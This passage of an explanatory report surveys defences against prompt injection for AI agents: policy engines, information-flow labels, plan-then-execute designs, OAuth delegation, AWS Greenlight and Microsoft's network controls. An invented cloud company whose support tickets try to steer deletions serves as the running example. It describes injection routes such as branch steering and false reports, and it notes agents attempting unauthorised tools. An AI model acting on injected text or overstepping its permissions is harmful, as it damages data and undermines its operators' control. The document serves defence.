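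The tests used GPT-4o as the agent and as the policy model. On AgentDojo, the office benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in task completion. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The remaining ASB attacks mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the ASB rate to zero, but the people who wrote them knew the benchmark, and a company seldom knows in advance which tools an attacker will choose.

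For these main results, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver stopped nothing. The 1.0% rate mostly reflects how well the policy model resisted a standard attack. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which would be a light burden if real work resembled the benchmark.

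*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment, warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may cause the model that updates the policies to loosen them. The solver check protects against the second problem only if whoever approves policy expansions is willing to refuse some.

Progent is easier to adopt than designs that require a new kind of agent, because it sits between an agent and its tools. In tests with LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, it kept the attack success rate to around 1%. It also adds protection to models that already resist injection, lowering the rate with Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

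### Labels that follow the data

In mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't relax. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to agents in a system named SEAgent. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. While the agent works, SEAgent records in a graph which tool or agent has passed information to which. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths.

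One of its four standard policies forbids a path from untrusted outside data to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. In the invented company, the tool that reads tickets would be labeled as a source of untrusted data, and the deletion tool as one that makes such changes. This policy allows all 40 deletions until the assistant opens the support queue, and none afterwards. The engineer's job needs six, so the company would have to add a rule about bucket names or decide what to delete without using the tickets.

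SEAgent's guarantee depends on complete labels and rules, because it allows any call that no policy matches. Progent blocks such calls by default. A SEAgent policy can also let the user decide whether to allow a call, and a user who chooses "always allow" creates a permanent exception.

In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. It also stopped every attack that arrived through a document database. Without protection, those attacks had success rates of roughly 50% to 80%.

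Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent made more correct tool calls than the unprotected agent in jobs with one tool (75% against 70%) but fewer in jobs with two (71% against 79%). It raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, before changing a health record or booking an appointment. The team notes that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these alarms, but strangers can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would create a security risk.

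The attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, so the results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks the same policies would have blocked. Some of those tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is the kind of path that SEAgent forbids.

The policy check took about six milliseconds or less. SEAgent's memory component, which selects what to carry over between requests, added more overhead on API-Bank's short conversations, where it increased token use by about a third and the average time from under 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. In longer conversations among several agents, it reduced token use because each request carried less history.

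Information-flow control labels the data itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. If the assistant derives z from x and y, then z is untrusted if either source is, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

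If a summary combines an invoice that only Alice and Bob may read with a note that only Bob and Carol may read, only Bob may read the summary. Before each tool call, a policy engine allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence it, and allows data to go only to people on its readers list. The company has to supply correct labels and decide which actions count as consequential.

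Applied strictly, the first rule would stop the assistant from deleting anything after reading a ticket. FIDES therefore gives the main model a variable name in place of the ticket's text. A separate model without tools can read the text and answer a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The policy may accept a yes-or-no answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because it carries at most one bit of information.

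Small answers can add up, however. If the assistant asks about each of the 40 buckets, the answers carry 40 bits, enough to specify any subset of them. The company can limit this by starting from trusted data. If AWS's own access dates leave 9 candidates and the tickets can only remove buckets from that list, a hostile ticket can't endanger the other 31.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o and one fixed attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy engine. This result is stronger evidence of security than the same result from a trained model would be, because rewording an attack doesn't change what the policy engine allows. An attacker would have to find harmful actions that the policy permits, and the benchmark may not include those.

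The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. Its last column shows how many tasks have steps that depend on what the agent finds along the way.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
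| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed 16 to 46 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. GPT-4o caused part of this loss by confusing variable names and opening data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably complete more. The rest of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment. Those tasks will fail with any model unless someone changes the policy or vouches for the file.

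Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to this comparison. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without asking, so its high scores assume any number of approvals, while FIDES gets none. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

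Labels reduce the number of actions a person must review to those that the policy can't clear. The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and rules in advance, so it can avoid unnecessary violations. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approval, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also have the user vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. The engineer could vouch for the ticket queue once instead of approving six deletions. That decision is harder to make well because it covers every sentence in the queue, whereas a deletion prompt shows the name of one bucket. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals without attacks and assumed the user would give them, so their figures show how much work the design saves but not how many mistakes people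 would make.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting agents so that untrusted text an agent has read can't trigger a consequential action. Their six designs for such agents would work roughly as follows for the storage job.

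| Pattern | The storage job | What a ticket can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and sees no results | Nothing, because the model never reads tickets |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the sequence of calls before it reads anything | The bucket names that go into the deletion calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and returns only yes or no | The answer about that one ticket |
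| Dual LLM | One model plans, while another without tools reads the tickets | Answers that the planner handles without seeing them |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, which software then runs | The values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the request from the model's context once it has turned it into a query | Tickets need another pattern, since this one deals with hostile text in the request |

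Map-reduce suits the support queue because a hostile ticket can't change the answer about a genuine one. If a single "yes" is enough to protect a bucket, a hostile ticket can at worst keep the company paying for storage it doesn't need.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a dual LLM with code and labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that uses temporal logic to check plans before they run, describes how the original works. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the engineer's request, the program might list the buckets, check when someone last opened each one, ask a second model whether any ticket mentions it, and delete the buckets that are idle and unmentioned. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it,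 and before every call it runs a policy that allows or denies the call.

A ticket therefore can't add a step. If the program contains no call that changes who can read a bucket, no ticket can add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this for agents of this type with machine-checked proofs. An injection can only falsify an answer that the plan then uses. The guarantee assumes the engineer's request is honest, since the planner treats it as fully trusted.

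The program deletes or keeps a bucket depending on the second model's answer about the tickets, so a false answer can still cause it to delete the wrong bucket. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, describes this as branch steering, because untrusted data selects among branches that the planner wrote in advance. The bucket's name came from AWS and counts as trusted, so a policy that checks only the name will allow the deletion. The interpreter's labels can also fail to record that a value depended on an untrusted condition.

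Branches can leak information too. If the assistant sends a reminder only to customers with unpaid invoices, anyone who learns that a reminder went out also learns that an invoice is unpaid, even if the message contains no confidential text. FIDES also allows this kind of leak, because its guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would stop an agent from making almost any visible change after it has read something confidential.

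CaMeL's policies are Python functions for particular tools, and their guarantee covers only what they check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an email-sending policy that requires a trusted subject and body. Outsiders can't influence either, but the policy doesn't check the recipient's address, so it allows one taken from an untrusted message. Whoever writes the deletion policy must similarly choose whether to check the bucket's name, the reason for deleting it, or both.

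The extra work also costs money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a graphical interface. Compared with an unprotected agent, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. The two versions were about equally useful, but FIDES used more tokens because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step. Adding models to cross-check the screen raised CaMeL's token use to 6.57 times the unprotected agent's, and those models still missed some manipulated screens.

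CaMeL doesn't let the planner's program define its own functions or use recursion. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which allows richer programs by moving the check to before the program runs. The agent writes ordinary Scala 3 code, and the standard compiler rejects code that could let classified data escape. TACIT can also work alongside policies that check values at run time.

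### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Designs that plan before acting get their strongest results on tasks that suit this approach. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks force an agent to revise its plan. For example, from an instruction to pay a particular bill, an agent can already plan the two calls it needs, one to read the file and one to send the money. CaMeL completed many such tasks while keeping attack success near zero.

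AgentDyn contains 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, all of which require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues judged none of the defences in the main comparison fit for deployment. Some let too many attacks through, and most of the others blocked legitimate work. CaMeL had the largest loss in task completion. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL's AgentDyn results are zero for every model on all three measures, the same scores a program that did nothing would get. The measures are task completion without an attack, task completion under attack, and attack success.

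Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because its policy model struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools. AgentDyn offers about 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. The AWS MCP Server can call about 15,000 operations, most of them through a single tool, so a policy model would have to write precise rules for that tool's arguments.

AgentDyn's results may be too pessimistic for everyday work, since its designers made every task require replanning. AgentDojo's results are too optimistic, though Costa and colleagues, using a broader definition, class more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data. The share of tasks that require replanning in a real cloud team lies somewhere between the two benchmarks, and a company could estimate its own share by reviewing a month of requests.

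*AutoDojo* sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. Eighteen are fully specified, 30 leave some of an action's details open, and 12 leave open which action to take. The engineer's request belongs to the second group. A planner can infer from the request that the job ends in deletions, but not which ones. Before the assistant opens a ticket, the planner can therefore rule out every operation except listing, reading and deleting. This removes most of what an attacker could do in the account, but any deletion remains possible until something limits deletions to specific names.

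Policies for these designs also take effort to write. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. A cloud company would have to write similar policies for its own tools and redo some of that work whenever the tools changed.

### When the policy is wrong, or the harm is inside it

The number of permitted deletions alone doesn't show how safe a policy is. Several versions of the engineer's policy allow exactly six.

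| Policy | Permitted deletions | Needed buckets a ticket could still destroy |
|---|---|---|
| The role alone | 40 | 34 |
| Buckets that nobody has opened for 90 days | 9 | 3 |
| The six unused buckets by name | 6 | None |
| Six names, with the tax records in place of an unused bucket | 6 | 1 |
| The correct six names, still in force after a team has started using two of the buckets again | 6 | 2 |

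The last case reflects a known weakness of AC4A, whose permissions stay in force until someone removes them. Sharma and Grossman discuss permissions that expire after one use, but these wouldn't help here, because the assistant hasn't yet used its permission to delete either bucket. A time limit would help if it expired before the team came back to the buckets.

A model that drafts the list will sometimes get a name wrong. If it gets each name right 99% of the time, independently, about 6% of six-name lists will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^6). The mistake deletes a bucket only if the assistant then tries to delete the one wrongly listed. If the same model drafts the policy and chooses the deletions, it may misread "no longer use" in the same way both times, and the policy will permit the error. A policy drafted from the request alone therefore protects better against a hostile ticket, which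 arrives later, than against a misunderstanding of the request.

Harm can occur without a forbidden call. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that leads an agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid options. In the invented company, an assistant with permission to answer tickets could give a customer false information in a reply that complies with every rule about recipients.

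Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, and FIDES by default treats the assistant's answers to its own user as harmless. Suppose a ticket makes the assistant report that the tax records are obsolete. The policy engine would block the assistant from deleting them, but the engineer might believe the report, open the console and delete the bucket by hand. AWS would check the engineer's own permissions, and the task policy would not apply.

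## Permission systems in use at cloud providers and operators

AWS checks the permissions of whichever identity sends a request, so it can refuse a deletion from an AI agent and allow the same deletion when an engineer requests it directly. Before a company connects an agent to its cloud account, it therefore has to decide whose identity the agent will use. The agent can act under its own role, with all the rights of the person who asked, or, through delegation, with a limited and recorded share of that person's rights.

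### Whose rights the agent uses

Suppose again that the engineer's team owns 12 of the company's 40 buckets, including the 6 unused ones. The engineer may delete any of the 12 and change the team's servers and databases.

| Arrangement | Deletions a hostile ticket could reach | Other changes within reach | Whom CloudTrail records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own role | 40 | Whatever else the role allows | The role, but no person |
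| The engineer's full rights | 12 | The team's servers and databases | The engineer, but not the assistant |
| A delegated share | 12, or 6 if the grant names them | None | Both, if every system on the way passes both on |

Giving an agent its own role works well when no particular person requests the job, such as a nightly clean-up. It works badly when many people share the agent, because the role needs enough permissions for the user who needs the most. A trainee who isn't allowed to delete anything could then get a bucket deleted by asking the agent. Sharing a role also makes the records harder to trace. AWS explains that if a request comes from a role called BusinessAnalytics, it takes extra work to find out which user was behind it.

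Letting an agent use a person's full permissions takes the least setup. Coding agents on laptops often work this way, including those that reach AWS through its MCP proxy. Unless some software marks the agent's requests, an investigator can't tell them from the person's own.

Delegation combines several limits. Let U be the calls the user may make, A the calls the company allows this agent to make for anyone, and S the calls covered by this particular grant. The agent can make only the calls in

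U ∩ A ∩ S.

A mistake in one of these sets does less harm because the other two still apply. If an administrator gives the agent permission to delete all 40 buckets, the engineer's rights still limit it to 12.

AWS has supported part of this for years through session policies, which a program can attach when it takes on a role. AWS then allows only what both the role and the session policy permit. The resulting credentials can expire after as little as 15 minutes. Once the engineer has approved the six names, ordinary software could obtain credentials that allow it to delete only those six buckets. The agent must not have access to the broader credentials, or it could use them instead.

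### Delegation step by step

The engineer first signs in to the company's identity provider, the system that holds employees' accounts. The sign-in establishes who is making the request, which a voice transcript cannot do.

Next, the engineer consents to the access that the assistant's application requests, or an administrator consents for everyone. OAuth divides this access into scopes, which usually describe kinds of operation, such as reading tickets or deleting buckets. The engineer or administrator grants them before the assistant has looked at anything, so they can't include the names of the six unused buckets.

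The identity provider then issues a short-lived token. An extension to OAuth published in 2020 defines one field for the person whose authority the token carries and another for the program acting for them. Other fields specify which service should accept the token, which scopes it covers and when it expires. The provider signs the token, so neither the model nor the author of a ticket can change a field without invalidating the signature.

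A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copied token. It offers little protection against an agent that misuses a valid token, because the agent can do damage before the token expires. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds.

When the assistant calls a tool, software at the tool or at a gateway in front of it checks the token's signature, expiry time and scopes. Delegation can fail unnoticed if the tool accepts the engineer's token but then calls AWS under its own broad role, because AWS checks only that role. Teleport, a company that sells access control software, reports that AgentCore's gateway checks by default whether a request is well formed but doesn't pass the caller's identity to the tools behind it. Every user's request then reaches AWS under the same role.

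AWS's trusted identity propagation can close this gap for services that support it. According to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview*, the receiving service receives the requester's identity and authorizes the request based on that person's permissions. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes an older variant that only logged the user's identity and did not use it for authorization. A company should find out which variant its tools use, because a log entry can show the engineer's name even when the role can delete all 40 buckets.

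*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows a CloudTrail log entry that identifies the user, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop. The method relies on coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which include a session number in the settings they pass to programs they start. A small program on the laptop reads that number when it requests AWS credentials. A feature of macOS 27 lets the identity provider verify that the request comes from an unaltered copy of this program, and AWS copies the details into CloudTrail.

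If the hypothetical company keeps its agents' conversations, an investigator could use the session number to find the one behind a deletion and read the ticket that led to it. An access rule can also use the same details to let people read certain files but deny their agents access.

Steele presents this as a demonstration. An AI model wrote all of the code, and he hasn't reviewed it closely. He warns that a malicious agent could hide its presence by starting a tool with clean settings, so a missing session number would not prove that a person made the request. The method therefore helps most with accidents.

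### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP applies these OAuth steps to tools. When an assistant contacts a protected remote server without a token, the server rejects the request and sends back details of where the user can sign in. After the user signs in and approves access, the assistant attaches the resulting token to every later request.

A June 2025 revision requires the assistant to state which server a token is for, and requires servers to reject tokens meant for other servers. A server must not forward the user's token to another service. If the invented company's ticket server needs data from a billing service, it has to obtain a separate token. Otherwise the billing service would receive a token issued for a different purpose, and the ticket server could become a confused deputy.

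A revision in November 2025 made it easier to grant access gradually. A server can request another scope when an operation requires it, so the assistant could start with permission to list buckets and request permission to delete them only after finding some to delete.

The standard lets whoever builds a server decide whether to require authorisation and which scopes to define. A server running on the engineer's own laptop normally uses whatever credentials it finds there. A server that offers a single scope for all its tools complies with the standard, but an engineer who approves that scope to read tickets also approves the use of every other tool. A deletion triggered by prompt injection passes the authorisation checks if the approved scopes cover it.

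### Agent identities at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

To tell agents apart, a provider has to give each one an identity. AWS began previewing this at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS compares a program's actual environment with a template, then issues a short-lived credential in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The preview works with AgentCore and AWS's Kubernetes service. Tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten that to one hour.

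In 2025, Google released a preview of a similar SPIFFE identity for agents on its Vertex AI platform. The identity ties an agent's tokens to a certificate in the agent's environment, so a copied token should fail elsewhere. This addresses a weakness that the AgentCorruption attack exploited, where stolen credentials worked on the attacker's computer.

Microsoft previewed Entra Agent ID in May 2025. It records a human sponsor for each agent, lets agents act under their own identity or for a signed-in user, and keeps them out of some of the most powerful administrative roles. Investigators can ask the sponsor about an agent that has no current user.

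An identity doesn't limit an agent's access by itself. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) argues that an agent with a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called. Separate identities make it possible to give each agent narrow permissions, but an administrator with 20 agents still has to write 20 sets of them.

KBY Technologies also reports AWS's principle that an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. This sets U as the upper limit and would stop the trainee from using the assistant's power to delete. An administrator's agent could still hold all of the administrator's rights, so on its own the principle does little to limit the agents that could do the most damage.

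### NIST and the security agencies

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, could be used to identify AI agents, limit their access and record whose authority they used. The centre asked companies for comments and imposed no requirements.

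In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), national cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to give each agent its own verified identity and short-lived credentials, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. They also say system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. This advice is based more on long experience with ordinary accounts than on measurements of agents.

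David C of the British NCSC cites a rule that ties a model's privileges to whoever wrote the text it reads. This rule is stricter than delegation, which lets an assistant keep the engineer's permissions even after it opens a ticket someone else wrote. A company could follow the rule and still use delegation by having one agent read the tickets and another, which never sees their text, delete buckets.

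### AgentCore Policy and the Cedar language

Identities and tokens establish who is acting and broadly what they may do. A company may also want rules about individual calls, such as one that stops any agent from deleting a bucket labelled "records". AWS sells a policy engine, AgentCore Policy, for such rules. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) introduced it in December and emphasises that its controls operate outside the agent's code. The engine was still in preview when S&P Global (2026) reviewed AgentCore in January, and AWS made it generally available in March.

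Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS created. The rules have nearly the same parts as IAM rules but govern calls to the agent's tools, and the engine, like IAM, refuses any call that no rule permits. A matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so an administrator can protect the tax records with one rule, without checking every permission that colleagues add later.

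The assistant's calls pass through AgentCore's gateway, where the engine applies the rules before a call reaches a tool. The model can't edit the rules or override the engine's decisions. But the rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway. If the assistant also has a command shell and finds AWS credentials on the machine, it can send a request straight to AWS, and only IAM will check it.

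A Cedar decision also depends on the facts that accompany the request. The assistant's deletion call contains the bucket's name but not the date somebody last opened it. To enforce the 90-day rule, the company would have to supply the date from a trustworthy source, build the check into the deletion tool or have someone maintain a list of permitted names. If the model supplied the date, a hostile ticket could influence the value.

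Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model draft it in Cedar. AWS adds automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules. This can reveal, for example, that a drafted rule permits everything or can never apply. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* presents automated reasoning as the main advance over safety instructions in a prompt.

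### What Greenlight proves

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to whole sequences of tool calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how a team would use it:

1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent all tools and network destinations, and the team chooses which to allow.
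2. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, which checks every call.

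The analysis can find harmful combinations, such as reading one customer's invoice and then writing to another customer, even if separate rules allow each step. Greenlight's rules can also refer to what has already happened in the task.

Its guarantee has a precise form. Let M be Greenlight's model of the tools, P the approved rules, and L(P, M) the set of all sequences of calls that the rules permit in that model. For a requirement φ, a successful proof establishes that

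φ(σ) holds for every sequence σ in L(P, M).

An assistant might be required never to delete a bucket unless a tool has reported earlier in the task that nobody has opened it for 90 days. With ten tools, a task of 20 calls has 10^20 possible sequences, even before counting variations in the details of each call. That is too many to test, but a solver can prove that the requirement holds for all of them by analyzing the rules instead of trying each case. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it still holds when a hostile ticket steers the assistant.

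A proof that a rule holds covers every scenario in the model, but someone has to run it again when the tools or the rules change. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that a rule shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any other, so companies need to test each rule only once. This describes the method badly, because one success cannot show that a rule holds in every scenario.

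*AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on what the proof does not cover. He bases much of his account on AWS's documentation, which he praises for listing its assumptions. The examples in the table apply his points to the invented company.

| Outside the proof | How the assistant could still delete a needed bucket |
|---|---|
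| Whether a tool's report is true | The access-date tool overlooks one way of opening files and reports a busy bucket as idle |
| Facts that no rule or call supplies | Greenlight doesn't know that the person who approved the deletion has changed teams |
| Other spellings of a value | A rule protects buckets labelled "finance", and one carries the label "Finance Dept" |
| Connections that nobody included | Another team has set up a second gateway with its own deletion tool |
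| Whether the rule is right | Nobody has opened the tax records for 90 days, so the rule allows their deletion |

Some checks also end without an answer. According to CBINEWS, Dickson says mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one. The case in the last row of the table should worry the engineer most, because everything in it works as designed.

Writing the rules may take more effort than proving things about them. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Info-Tech, points out that security, legal and finance staff first have to agree on them. An instruction to treat upset customers with good judgement is hard to formalise, unlike a limit on refunds. He also asks what happens when an agent attempts something that no rule covers. If the tool is unlisted, the system refuses by default. An approved tool used in a way that nobody foresaw is a harder case, because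 the result depends on how narrowly the team approved it.

If the model that drafts the rules is given logs from a period when the assistant was deleting the wrong buckets, it may treat those deletions as normal work and propose a rule that allows them. The reviewer could catch this only by recognising that the deletions were mistakes.

*AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman of AWS argued for Greenlight in his keynote by saying that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a success rate of about 35% over 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent and each one ruins the task, the figure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Greenlight stops only errors that break a rule. If half of the errors break a rule, and the agent recovers after every refusal, the success rate rises to 0.9995^1000, or about 61%.

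The early users that Pogorelec lists, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, describe their plans for Greenlight but don't report results. KBY Technologies found no price or date for general availability. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to use such tools. That fits poorly with the idea that a developer can have the agent governed by typing one request.

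### Eight months in Microsoft's network

Results from working systems are rare. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., July 2026) describes how Microsoft controls the agents that help run its cloud network across hundreds of data centres. Over eight months, more than 20 agents worked under the system and resolved over 1,400 operational tasks. The team reports no unauthorised writes (operations that change something).

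Each request from an agent carries what the team calls a compound identity. It consists of a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident that prompted the work. The agent gets only the access that all of these allow, which is the U ∩ A ∩ S of delegation. Software then checks the request at five levels:

- whether the requester belongs to a group that may use the platform at all
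- whether the agent may use this tool
- whether it may use this function of the tool, such as reading a device's details
- whether the values in the request are acceptable, such as the name of a data centre
- whether the circumstances fit, for example an active incident and at most ten devices.

Any level can deny a request, and the system denies any request that nobody has permitted. The teams that own the tools write each tool's access rules in text files, and colleagues review every change before it takes effect.

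The strongest restriction is that agents can't change the core platform or the network devices. When an agent finds a problem there, it hands the repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested.

| System | AI agent | Automated workflow | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data, office and development tools | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
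| Core platform | Read | Read and write | Read, and write with temporary extra rights |
| Network devices, through a proxy | Read | Read and write | Read and write, with temporary extra rights |
| Network devices, directly | No access | No access | Emergencies only |

This resembles the action selector, a research design in which a model picks from a fixed list of actions, except that Microsoft's agents read untrusted material such as incident descriptions. A misleading description could make an agent choose the wrong playbook or the wrong devices, but it can't make the playbook perform a step it doesn't contain. Several people must approve the riskiest changes, and agents can't start that approval process.

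The result of zero is hard to interpret because Malik and colleagues never define "unauthorised". It may mean a write that the rules didn't permit. Zero would then show that the software enforced its rules, but that follows almost directly from a design in which agents have no write access to the core systems. It may instead mean a write that the responsible person didn't want. To count those, somebody would have had to review whether each playbook run was appropriate, and the paper describes no such review.

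If the assistant in the invented company ran an approved playbook that deleted the tax records, the count would stay at zero under the first meaning and rise to one under the second.

The team recorded 1,474 playbook runs, which is probably where the figure of over 1,400 tasks comes from. Even if somebody had checked every run and found nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.2% (the 95% confidence limit for zero observed failures), or about three bad runs in the same period.

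The system also blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts that it detected, a count that excludes any it missed. The paper doesn't report how many of the 47 came from attackers and how many from agents trying tools they weren't allowed to use, but the team found that agents regularly try such tools. That finding agrees with the laboratory result that agents often overstep without an attacker, and it is a good argument for refusing by default.

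The team had no comparison group of the same agents under ordinary roles, so it is unclear whether those agents would have made dozens of harmful changes in eight months or none. The team could have learned more by inviting attackers to plant misleading incident reports, or by having reviewers judge what the agents would have done with write access in a copy of the network. The researchers were Microsoft employees describing their own system, so they had an interest in a favourable account, and nobody outside the company can inspect the logs.

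Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, agents and playbooks process thousands of operations a day, but a results table lists 450 daily operations for all the agents. The 1,474 playbook runs add only about six a day if they cover the whole eight months. The team may have counted different things for each figure, but the paper doesn't include an explanation.

The evidence on delays and wrong refusals is better. The checks took an average of 3.2 milliseconds, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At 450 operations a day, that would be about four wrong refusals every three days. When the tool teams took over managing the rules from a central group in the fourth month, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Faster changes can improve security indirectly, because people who wait a week for a permission tend to ask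 for a broader one.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Rules about values rely on text patterns, so a rule that blocks names beginning with "prod-" won't protect a live system with a different name. Output from one agent can mislead another that trusts it. The tool teams may also lack the expertise to write good rules.

Delegation works only while the person whose authority the agent uses has an active session. If a network fault occurs at three in the morning, there may be nobody logged in. The company can wake somebody up, which loses much of the benefit of automation, or let the agent act under its own role until morning.

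## Studies of approval and surveys of practice

Asking an engineer to approve a repair helps only if the engineer can tell a good request from a bad one. Progent, Microsoft's network controls and Meta's Rule of Two all rely on this ability at some point. In studies from 2026 that tested it, people often approved requests or accepted work that they should have rejected.

### The case for asking

Someone who gives an agent a task knows things that aren't in any rule. A policy engine can confirm that the agent is allowed to delete a storage bucket that nobody has opened for 90 days, but the engineer may know that the tax office will want its contents in April. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer, describes human oversight as one of the main ways "user intent remains attached to machine autonomy."

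Approval also makes a specific employee responsible for a decision. If the law requires the company to keep its tax records, an employee with the authority to decide should be accountable for deleting them, and a logged approval identifies that employee.

Many practitioners want to keep some decisions for themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative rights on a machine, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. In answer to another question, 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

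### How often people say yes

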